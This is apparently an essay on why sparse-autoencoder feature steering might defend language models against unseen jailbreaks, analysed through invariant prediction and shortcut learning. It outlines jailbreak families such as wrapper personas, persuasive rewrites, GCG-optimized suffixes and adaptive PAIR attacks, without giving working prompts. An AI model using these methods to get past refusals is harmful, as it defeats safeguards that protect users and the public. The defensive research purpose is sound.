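# Why interventions in a sparse feature basis might generalize to unseen jailbreaks

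## Jailbreaks, activation steering and sparse features

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get an answer to such a request anyway. Activation steering can defend a model by changing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A recent variant uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) chose features using five known jailbreaks. They found that steering these features also helped against other kinds of jailbreak, and that it reduced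 the model's general abilities less than ordinary steering did.

That is surprising, because a defence fitted to examples tends to work on inputs similar to those examples. All five training jailbreaks put a fixed block of text around the harmful request. A dictionary of 65,000 or more features presumably has many that respond to the wording of these blocks, which is absent from a reworded request. *Steering Beyond the Support* says that steering methods usually fail on unseen attacks, because they learn from a small, fixed set of jailbreaks while real ones keep changing.

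Studies disagree about how reliable the effect is. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests inside plausible tasks, such as running a film's crowdfunding campaign. Earlier SAE steering methods either had too little effect or looked safe only because the model's output had collapsed. But these tests used base models, which have not been trained to be assistants, so they are weak evidence about models that already refuse the plain request. Assogba and colleagues attribute earlier failures partly to steering only a handful of features, whereas they often needed to steer tens to hundreds. Yet *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering a single feature made two models refuse more unsafe prompts, though the effect was smaller on one test set than on the others.

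Defences that don't use SAEs can also transfer to unseen attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns to rescale some of a model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. On the open model OpenChat-3.5, it raised the rejection rate for harmful prompts from 43% to 92% over nine attacks, six of them absent from training. The narrower question is therefore why a sparse intervention should transfer better than a dense one when both start from the same few attacks.

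### Families of jailbreak, and what "unseen" means

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, write a jailbreak as a transformation $T$ of a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse:

$$P_{\text{jailbreak}} = T(P_{\text{harm}})$$

The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge compares the response with the original request because the transformed prompt may not resemble it. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same method, or roughly the same kind of $T$.

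Wrapper jailbreaks keep the request word for word and add text around it. The added text might be an amoral persona for the model, or an instruction to give a second "developer mode" answer or write an encyclopedia article on the topic. Researchers can therefore compare activations on the same request tokens with and without the wrapper.

Some jailbreaks rewrite the request itself. In persuasive rewrites, another language model rephrases the request using appeals to authority, evidence or logic. Other rewrites split sensitive words into pieces, put the request in a cipher or translate it.

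Optimized suffixes are strings of tokens that a search algorithm finds and appends to the request. The best-known algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to find token swaps that make a harmful answer more likely. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran GCG for 500 steps to build each 20-token suffix. GCG is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Most wrappers and rewrites are black-box attacks, which need only the chat interface.

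Adaptive attacks use the model's replies to shape later prompts, so there is no fixed template for a defender to learn. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacking language model proposes a prompt, reads the response and tries again, up to twenty times in the tests by Assogba and colleagues. Multi-turn attacks work similarly over a conversation, moving gradually towards the harmful request.

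These boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses a different set of seven, and *JailMeter* (2026) uses five. Xu and colleagues put persuasive rewrites and PAIR in separate types, but Assogba and colleagues class both as re-writers. The choice of scheme therefore determines whether PAIR counts as a new family for a defence that has already been exposed to persuasive rewrites.

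"Unseen" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can refer to a new prompt, meaning a familiar template with a request that was not in the training data, or to a new template, such as a different persona wrapper. In the strict sense, an unseen jailbreak comes from a family that is absent from the data used to build the defence, which is by far the hardest of the three tests.

Jailbreak prompts that seem new can closely resemble earlier ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, reports that the released prompts for one suffix attack all share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix. A detector could do well on them without being tested on a second harmful request, so the study builds a replacement set with 850 distinct ones. The study's prompt collection also lists three sets of persuasive rewrites as separate families, although they differ only in which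 model generated the text. Holding out one of the three would therefore be a weak test of transfer. Xu and colleagues also criticize human-designed attacks for often reusing fixed patterns, which makes it easier for a new attack to resemble an old one.

### Steering with a difference of means

The standard way to find a steering direction is to subtract one average from another. Take $N$ plain harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse, and $M$ jailbreaks, which it tends to answer. Record the activation $h$ at one layer for each prompt, then compute

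$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(\text{plain}_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h(\text{jailbreak}_j)$$

At run time, add the result to the model's activations at that layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The vector points from the average jailbreak towards the average plain request, so adding it should make refusal more likely. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the general form of this calculation, for two sets that can differ in size.

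In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question with opposite answers, so that whatever the two prompts had in common would cancel in the subtraction. They averaged over hundreds of pairs, where an earlier method had used one, to reduce noise in the vector.

However, pairing does not remove irrelevant differences that all the pairs share. If every jailbreak in the set is longer than its plain partner, or every one sets up a persona, the average keeps that difference along with the one that matters. More pairs of the same kind will not help, because the error is systematic. In the persona case, the vector then contains a component that is useless or harmful when the next attack has no persona.

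Steering is also sensitive to the choice of layer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about hallucination, where it scored 0.36 without steering. Steering at the best of 22 layers raised the score to 0.80, while steering at the layer ranked highest by a quick-to-compute measure of separation raised it to 0.48. They also warn that conclusions from multiple-choice tests do not necessarily carry over to free text, where jailbreaks cause harm.

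### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The model's own activation coordinates form what researchers call a dense basis: nearly all the numbers are non-zero for any token, and a single coordinate rarely stands for one thing. An SAE re-expresses the same vector in terms of many more directions, of which only a few are active at once. For an activation $h$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $d$, the encoder and decoder are

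$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero (some SAEs use other functions that also set most entries to zero). Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction $d_i$. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

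$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The term on the left penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the sum penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this version to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

L0 is the average number of active features per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The reconstruction error, $e = h-\hat{h}$, is the part of the activation that the SAE misses. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, L0 was below 300 and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% outside the dictionary.

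A toy case shows the mechanics. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three directions: $d_1=(1,1)$, $d_2=(1,-1)$ and $d_3=(-1,0)$. Let the encoder compute

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{h_1+h_2}{2}\right),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{h_1-h_2}{2}\right),\quad z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1)$$

with no decoder bias. Say that feature 1 tracks harmful intent, feature 2 tracks role-play and feature 3 tracks something unrelated.

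| Prompt | Activation | Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (3, 3) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Same request in a role-play wrapper | (3, −1) | (1, 2, 0) | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Unrelated prompt | (−2, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) |

The three prompts have one, two and one active features, so L0 is 4/3. The dictionary can hold more directions than dimensions because they are rarely all active at once. Templeton and colleagues start from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that language models store concepts in a similar way.

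We can build a defence from the first two rows. The dense difference, plain minus jailbreak, is $(0,4)$. In features, this is $+2$ on harmful intent and $-2$ on role-play. Keeping only the harmful-intent feature gives the steering vector $2d_1=(2,2)$.

The model then receives a persuasive rewrite, which also lowers harmful intent to 1 but has no role-play, so its activation is $(1,1)$. Sparse steering moves it to $(3,3)$, the same activation as the plain request. Dense steering moves it to $(1,5)$. This also restores harmful intent to 3, but it subtracts role-play that was never present, so the resulting activation is unlike that of any of the three prompts in the table.

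The example assumes that the defender already knew which feature to keep. Both features moved by two units in the training pair, so that pair alone can't show which one is right. If the defender had kept role-play instead, the vector would have been $(-2,2)$, the rewrite would have landed on $(-1,3)$ and harmful intent would have stayed at 1. A second attack without role-play would have helped, because only harmful intent would have changed in both attacks. The theory of invariant prediction makes this intuition precise.

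The toy vector $(2,2)$ is also an ordinary dense vector, and this holds in general. If $\Delta_i$ is the average change in feature $i$ and $S$ is the set of selected features, then steering them and adding back the reconstruction error amounts to

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i d_i$$

Assogba and colleagues derive this identity and confirm it numerically on four models. Once researchers have fixed the features and the strength, they no longer need the SAE. Any advantage must therefore come from which vector they choose by using the sparse basis, since a dense method could in principle have added the same one.

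### Three uses of the sparse basis

Steering selected features is one way to use an SAE, and it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE cannot reconstruct. Some variants do not reduce to one fixed vector. For example, Ding and colleagues choose features separately for each prompt and set them to zero.

An SAE can also be used without selecting any features, by replacing the whole activation $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and discarding the error. Saiyed and colleagues did this in six models, and the median success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 55% to 19%, even though the attack could optimize against the altered model.

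Sparse features can also be read with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. A probe does not change the model. It can be accurate even if it relies on a feature that has no influence on the model's answer, so accurate detection does not show that steering the same feature would work.

Evidence from one use of SAEs may not apply to another. Saiyed and colleagues took suffixes optimized against the unmodified Gemma-2 9B and tried them on versions with an SAE inserted. The suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with an L0 of 11 and 21.2% with an L0 of 310, so sparsity appeared to matter a great deal. However, Assogba and colleagues compared 13 SAEs for steering selected features and found no consistent relation between L0 and the quality of the result.

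### Five explanations

Five explanations could account for better transfer from sparse steering.

- Shared cause: many attacks work by changing the same internal variables, a possibility for which *Jailbreak steering generalization* (2024) found preliminary evidence, and the selected features carry those variables. Reversing the change then stops a new attack for the same reason that it stops a known one.
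- Noise reduction: a few well-chosen features give a cleaner steering direction than a dense average does, whether or not those features are causes. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, make this case for steering in general, amplifying the most discriminating features before they compute the vector.
- Selection procedure: the gain comes from how researchers pair the examples and test the features, more than from the sparse basis. Comparing the same words with and without a wrapper, and keeping only what shifts consistently, would be doing most of the work.
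- Similar attacks: the held-out attacks resemble the training attacks closely enough that any reasonable direction transfers. Different family names would then make the test look harder than it is.
- Broad suppression: the intervention makes the model refuse more, or follow instructions less, whatever the prompt. Jailbreaks fail along with some harmless requests.

Several of these explanations can be true together. Suppose that many jailbreaks work by exploiting the model's tendency to follow elaborate instructions. A feature for that tendency would be a shared cause, and turning it down would also make the model worse at following harmless instructions. Noise reduction could allow researchers to find such a feature from a few thousand prompts.

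## What invariant prediction requires

In the toy dictionary, a second attack without role-play would have shown which feature to keep. Invariant prediction generalizes this remedy by using data from several environments (here, attack families) to find variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. According to the shared-cause explanation, sparse selection finds such variables from a handful of known attacks. The theory of invariant prediction gives conditions under which this is possible, but a handful of similar attacks meets few of them.

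### Testing every subset of variables

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced the basic method, invariant causal prediction. It starts with an outcome $Y$ and candidate variables $X_1,\dots,X_p$. The assumption is that some set $C$ of the candidates predicts $Y$ by the same equation in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{k\in C}\gamma_k X^e_k + \varepsilon^e$$

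The coefficients $\gamma_k$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the variables in $C$. The distribution of the $X$ variables can change in any way. In a system of causal equations with no hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ meet these requirements as long as no environment involves an intervention on $Y$.

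The method tests every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one, to see whether a single regression on that subset fits all the environments with the same coefficients and error distribution. It then selects only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

If the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every selected variable belongs to $C$. This is because $C$ itself passes with probability at least 95%, and when it does, the intersection can't contain anything outside $C$. The guarantee holds even if the environments barely differ, but then the method usually selects nothing. In 100 simulated settings, Peters and colleagues found that false selections stayed within the 5% limit, while the error rates of other methods reached 40% or more. But their method had less power, and was the best at recovering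 the exact set of causes in only 23 of the settings.

Which variables the environments disturb matters more than how many environments there are. In a linear Gaussian system, Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all the causes of $Y$ if there is a separate intervention on every other variable. A single extra environment is also enough if it disturbs the noise of all those other variables at once by random amounts.

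Testing every subset is impractical, since $p$ variables have $2^p$ subsets. For an experiment with 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first used an ordinary predictive method to pick ten candidate causes for each target gene, then tested subsets of up to three. An SAE dictionary has at least ten times as many variables and would need similar screening. Screening is safe only if it keeps the true causes, and it may not when a shortcut predicts better than a cause does.

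### An example with one cause and one shortcut

Let $Y$ be the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, and let $H$ be its recognition that the request is harmful. Refusal depends on recognition plus noise:

$$Y = H + e$$

A second feature, $S$, is an effect of refusal. It might track a formal tone, which could go with refusal under one kind of wrapper and with compliance under another:

$$S = cY + u$$

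In attack family A, $c=1$. In family B, $c=-1$. The variables $H$, $e$ and $u$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on each subset gives these coefficients:

| Predictors | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 1 | 1 |
| $S$ | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| $H$ and $S$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, −1/2) |

The shortcut $S$ is tempting because adding it to $H$ halves the variance of the prediction error in family A, from 1 to 1/2. But on family B, the predictor fitted on family A has an error variance of 3.5, which is worse than the 2 from always guessing the average.

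The method selects no variables here, although it should select $H$, the only variable with a stable coefficient. The distribution of $H$ is the same in both families, so the distribution of $Y$ is too, and the empty subset passes the invariance test. The method can show that $H$ matters only if the environments disturb $H$ as well as $S$. For example, if the variance of $H$ is 2 in the second family, the variance of $Y$ rises from 2 to 3 and the empty subset fails.

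| $c$ in the two families | Variance of $H$ | Subsets that pass | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | empty, {H} | nothing |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and 2 | {H} | $H$ |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | all four | nothing |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | {H}, {H, S} | $H$ |

When $c=1$ in both families and $H$ does not shift, the two families are statistically identical, so the data provide no way to tell a cause from a shortcut. In the last row, the shortcut still does not vary, but the method selects only $H$ because it keeps only the variables that appear in every passing subset.

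Many later methods lack this protection. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) reviews seven of them, most of which look for one good invariant model instead of taking an intersection. It concludes that such methods can select variables that are not causes when the environments vary too little. In the last row, {H, S} is invariant and predicts better than {H}, so a method that chose the most accurate invariant subset would take both and then fail on a new family with $c=-1$. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every subset by estimating a coefficient for each variable in each environment and keeping variables whose coefficients are non-zero and nearly equal. This is much faster with many variables, but in the last row it would also keep $S$, whose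 coefficient is 1/2 in both families.

Whether a subset passes also depends on the test used. The faster of the two tests in the original method fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. Zhang and colleagues show that this test can miss changes in the coefficients. In the first row of the table, for example, if the two families supply equal amounts of data, the coefficients 2/3 and −2/3 cancel, so the pooled coefficient on $S$ is zero and the subset {S} passes.

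Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, address the opposite problem: under the strict guarantee, the method often selects few or no variables. This is especially likely when causes are strongly correlated with other variables, as neighbouring SAE features may well be. In one of their simulations, with eight true causes and a confidence level of 80%, the original method found one. From the same tests, they could also conclude that at least three of a particular group of four variables were causes. This looser kind of guarantee suits steering better, because a defender who steers a hundred features needs enough of them to be causes but can tolerate some that are not.

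### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs variables that mean something. Pixels don't, and neither do most single coordinates of a dense activation. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the variables from the data as well. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that a single classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible one in every training environment:

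$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, and 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, but 90% do in another's. The best use of the background differs between the two countries, so a representation that includes it violates the constraint, but the representation can still include the animal's shape.

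The constraint is hard to enforce exactly. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier and adds a penalty wherever scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in one environment:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated the idea with coloured images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour did so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, so ordinary training favours colour. In the test environment, colour was right only 10% of the time. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed a two-variable version of this problem. The ordinary predictor was wrong 90% of the time in the test environment, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) learned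 to use only the digit.

Kamath and colleagues then changed the numbers slightly, and IRMv1 failed. The digit now gave the right label 90% of the time, and the colour gave it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The best predictor that used only the digit had a test loss of 0.18. Ordinary training had 0.28, and the idealized form of IRMv1 had 0.38 because it relied on colour even more. Adding more training environments in which colour was wrong less than 28% of the time did not change the result. IRMv1 failed because its penalty does not fully capture the definition of invariance. With a linear classifier, some predictors that use colour also have zero penalty. In real neural networks the failure was milder, and IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training.

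Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments the full IRM method needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and $d$ shortcut dimensions have a relation to it that varies across environments. If the observed data are a linear function of all these features, the optimum of IRM is the right predictor if and only if there are more than $d$ environments.

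A weighted mixture of shortcuts can satisfy the invariance constraint if it is equally informative in every training environment. Each environment imposes one linear equation on the $d$ weights. With $d$ or fewer environments, these equations generally have a solution, so some mixture looks invariant. The objective favours that mixture because it also improves prediction on the training data. With more than $d$ environments, there is generally no such mixture.

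Five training attacks therefore cover at most four shortcut dimensions, but wrappers differ in at least six ways: length, tone, layout, persona, the position of the request and the rules they impose on the reply. The five attacks may also provide less variation than their number suggests. The training jailbreaks of Assogba and colleagues are all wrappers, so a signal for "there is text around this request" has the same relation to the outcome in all five, like $S$ when $c=1$ throughout.

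This arithmetic applies to the IRM objective in a linear model, with unlimited data and shortcuts that a learner can mix freely, not to every method. Arjovsky and colleagues often found two environments sufficient in their own experiments. If a predictor can use at most four shortcut features, five environments are generally enough to reveal that it relies on them, however many shortcuts exist. This follows from the same theorem and is an argument for sparsity. But Assogba and colleagues often steered tens to hundreds of features, far too many for five environments. And with 65,000 features and limited data, some small groups of shortcuts will look nearly invariant by chance.

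The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that agrees with the right one on almost all the training data and has a tiny IRM penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in environments far enough from the training ones. If the shortcuts reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. Avoiding this requires training environments that roughly cover the space of possible ones, and ordinary training would then do about as well. Good transfer to new attacks would then support the similar-attacks explanation, because the new attacks would have to lie close to the old ones.

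### Sparse changes in causal mechanisms

The best theoretical support for the shared-cause explanation comes from a hypothesis about how environments differ. A joint distribution can be written as a product with one factor per variable, each giving the distribution of that variable conditional on its direct causes:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid \text{causes of }X_i)$$

In a causal factorization of a joint distribution, each factor is a causal mechanism. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf and colleagues state the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of these factors. Their example is altitude and temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the countries, but the effect of altitude on temperature is nearly the same. If a researcher instead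 factors the data into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, both factors differ between the countries.

Similarly, in the example with $H$ and $S$, changing $c$ from 1 to −1 alters only the mechanism that produces $S$ from $Y$. But the same change alters two of the three factors in $P(S)\,P(H\mid S)\,P(Y\mid H,S)$, a factorization that ignores the causal order, so a simple difference in causal variables can look complicated in other variables.

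*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022) gives the example of a video game, where a keystroke changes a few things in the program's state but may change most of the pixels, for instance when the screen scrolls. Similarly, a jailbreak might change nearly every coordinate of an activation in a dense basis while changing only a few of the variables that the model uses, which sparse features are meant to capture. A method that found those variables could undo the change with few side effects.

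Some theorems show that sparsity can help to find the hidden variables. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) summarizes results by Lachapelle and colleagues about data from several known regimes, such as experimental treatments. If each regime shifts only some of the hidden variables, in a suitable pattern, then a model that learns which regime shifts which variable can recover the true variables, up to their order. Such guarantees are rare because many sets of hidden variables can usually explain the same data equally well.

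The theorems do not apply to standard SAEs, however, because the two kinds of sparsity are different. SAE training penalizes active features, whereas the causal methods, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes them, penalize links in an estimated structure over the hidden variables. SAE training normally uses no labels for attack families, and its objective does not favour features that a few attacks change in isolation. A feature that responds only to one template's wording could suit the SAE objective well, since it would be active on few tokens and help to reconstruct them. Selecting features that shift under attack uses some information about regimes, but only after training has fixed the dictionary.

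The shared-cause explanation requires the changes made by different attacks to overlap. The hypothesis that each change is sparse does not imply this overlap, even if the dictionary consists of true causal variables. For example, persuasive rewrites might lower the model's recognition of harm, while role-play wrappers might leave recognition intact and weaken its link to refusal. Both changes would be sparse, but a defence built against one would do nothing about the other.

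How researchers combine the attacks also matters. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) shows that pooling all the environments can make sparse changes look dense, even if any two environments differ in only one or two mechanisms. Comparing the environments in pairs preserves more information. A difference of means over five mixed jailbreaks is a pooled comparison, so researchers would use the same data better by computing the change separately for each attack and checking which features change in all of them.

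### Where jailbreaks break the assumptions

Peters and colleagues wrote about genes and education, not language models, so applying their theory to jailbreaks takes some interpretation. The natural reading treats each attack family as an environment, with plain harmful requests as one more. The variables are the strengths of SAE features at some layer, and the outcome is whether the model refuses, or how strongly it tends to.

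Standard steering data are poorly suited to this test because they contrast plain requests that the model refuses with jailbreaks that it answers. The outcome hardly varies within each jailbreak family, so a regression inside a family has almost no variation to explain. A wrapper that works on 60% of requests is more useful than one that always works, provided that researchers keep the failures. Discarding the failures also breaks the guarantee, because Peters and colleagues require that the grouping of the data not depend on the outcome.

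A second difficulty is that attackers choose the environments, so a defender wants worst-case protection. The theory offers this within limits. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, shows that in a linear model the causal coefficients minimize the worst-case prediction error over a very large class of environments. The class includes arbitrarily extreme environments, as long as they neither act on the outcome directly nor change how it depends on its causes. But an attacker has no reason to stay within this class, and anyone who knows the defence will look for prompts outside it.

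Some attacks probably act on refusal directly. The search for an optimized suffix, for example, doesn't require the suffix to hide the harm. Peters and colleagues partly address this problem by accepting a subset if it is invariant in all but a fixed number of environments. Five training attacks leave little room for exceptions, though. If researchers allow two, a subset can pass whenever any three attacks happen to agree.

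The features are also learned, so a cause may be left in the reconstruction error, where it cannot be selected, or the dictionary may measure it inaccurately. Suppose the dictionary contains a noisy version of recognition, $F = H + n$, where $n$ is independent noise with variance 1. The coefficient of $Y$ on $F$ is 1/2 when the variance of $H$ is 1, but 2/3 when it is 2. So the test rejects $F$ in the second row of the table above, where it would have correctly selected $H$. The shift in $H$ needed to rule out the empty subset also makes an imperfect measure of $H$ look unstable. A failed invariance test is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a shortcut.

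### Predicting refusal and changing it

This theory is about prediction, while steering is an intervention. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* illustrates the difference with a web shop that recommends a laptop to someone looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases predict each other equally well, but the recommendation makes little sense because causation runs from the laptop to the rucksack.

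For a feature $X$, invariant prediction means that the distribution of $Y$ given $X=x$ is the same in every attack family. An invariant effect means that adding some amount to $X$ changes $Y$ by the same amount in every family. A defence needs the second property, or at least an effect that is large enough everywhere. Neither property implies the other, as simple variations on the example show:

| Situation | Is the prediction from $H$ (and $S$ in the last row) invariant? | Does steering work? |
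|---|---|---|
| The attack lowers $H$ | Yes | Yes, raising $H$ restores refusal |
| The attack lowers $Y$ directly: $Y=H+e-2$ | No | Yes, adding 2 to $H$ compensates |
| The attack weakens the link: $Y=0.2H+e$ | No | Only with five times the strength |
| $S$ is an effect of $Y$, with $c=1$ in every family | Yes | No, if the defender steers $S$ |

The direct attack in the second row violates the central assumption of invariant causal prediction, so the method might select nothing. The defence still works, because raising recognition of harm produces a refusal. Transfer to an unseen attack therefore does not show that the attack works by lowering the steered feature. The attack may work in some other way, with the extra recognition of harm outweighing its effect. The broad-suppression explanation is an extreme case of this, in which the intervention pushes so strongly towards refusal that the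 model refuses almost anything, including harmless requests.

The last row extends the earlier warning about probes. Even if a feature predicts the outcome in every known attack, that does not show that steering it would work. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an invariant subset can also include an indirect cause, which influences the outcome only through another variable, in place of that other variable. This is an error if the aim is to list direct causes, but a defender can steer an indirect cause just as well.

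Invariant prediction is mostly used where experiments are expensive or impossible, but a researcher with access to a language model's activations can steer any feature and observe the effect. Testing each of $p$ features in each attack family takes $p$ interventions per family instead of $2^p$ subset tests, and it measures the effect directly. It would miss features that matter only in combination. It also doesn't establish that an effect generalizes to unseen families, because an effect that is the same in five known families may still be different in a sixth.

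## Whether sparsity favours causes over shortcuts

Invariant prediction finds causes by comparing attack families. Sparsity limits the number of features in a predictor or steering vector without making that comparison, so it favours causes only if they happen to need fewer features than shortcuts do.

### When few features means the right features

Consider again the example in which refusal $Y$ depends on recognition of harm $H$, and the shortcut $S = cY + u$ is an effect of refusal. Let $c = 1$ in every training family. The share of the variance of $Y$ that one feature explains is its squared correlation with $Y$:

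$$R^2_H=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=\frac{1^2}{1\cdot 2}=\frac12,\qquad R^2_S=\frac{2^2}{3\cdot 2}=\frac23$$

A rule limited to one feature therefore uses the shortcut. It favours $S$ over $H$ because only $S$ reflects the noise $e$ that went into the refusal. In a new family with $c=-1$, the one-feature rule has an error variance of 6, even worse than the 3.5 of the rule that uses both features. A regression test in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) shows the same pattern. Ordinary training gave an average loss of 0.16 on the training data and 1.37 on the test data, while the ideal invariant predictor had 0.46 on both.

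Sparsity would help if each shortcut were weak on its own. Suppose there are twenty shortcuts, $S_j = Y + u_j$, where each $u_j$ has variance 8. Each shortcut explains only 1/5 of the variance of $Y$, so the one-feature rule picks $H$. A rule that uses all 21 features can average away most of the shortcuts' noise, so it puts 5/7 of its weight on them.

The reverse is just as easy to construct. Suppose recognition of harm is the sum of twenty independent features (one for weapons, one for fraud and so on), and there is a single shortcut with the same noise variance of 8. Each harm feature explains 1/40 of the variance of $Y$, so the one-feature rule picks the shortcut. The dense rule adds up the harm features and gives the shortcut a weight of only 1/9.

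The table gives the error variance in a new family where every shortcut reverses sign. Always guessing the average would score 2.

| Arrangement | One feature | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in one feature, twenty weak shortcuts | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Cause split over twenty features, one shortcut | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Sparsity favours the cause when a few features carry it and the shortcuts are spread thinly over many. It isn't clear that SAE dictionaries meet this condition. Templeton and colleagues observed that larger dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into several narrower ones. This could spread recognition of harm over many features, while a single feature might capture a wrapper's fixed wording and little else.

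### Shortcuts are often the simpler signal

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes models in vision, language and other areas of machine learning that score well on a benchmark by using a rule that fails under other conditions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that learned to recognize pneumonia partly from metal tokens in X-ray images. These tokens were specific to particular hospitals and much easier to detect than a diseased lung.

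*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) measured how strongly networks prefer the easier signal. In one of its synthetic datasets, a single threshold on one coordinate separated the two classes. On each of several other coordinates, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them required four thresholds. Shah and colleagues trained three types of network on the data and then randomized some of the coordinates. Randomizing the simple coordinate reduced the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) to 0.5, which is chance. Randomizing all the complex coordinates left it at 1.0, a perfect score. Increasing the number of complex coordinates in the data did not change these results.

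This counts against preferring few features. The networks already relied on one coordinate out of many, which is about the sparsest solution available, and they would have failed completely if that coordinate had stopped predicting the label.

But this kind of simplicity differs from sparsity, because Shah and colleagues counted the pieces that a classifier needs on one coordinate, while sparse selection counts coordinates. Recognition of harm may be a very complicated function of the prompt yet a single feature in a middle layer, because the earlier layers have already computed it. The evidence for extreme simplicity bias also comes from artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this reliance on artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature.

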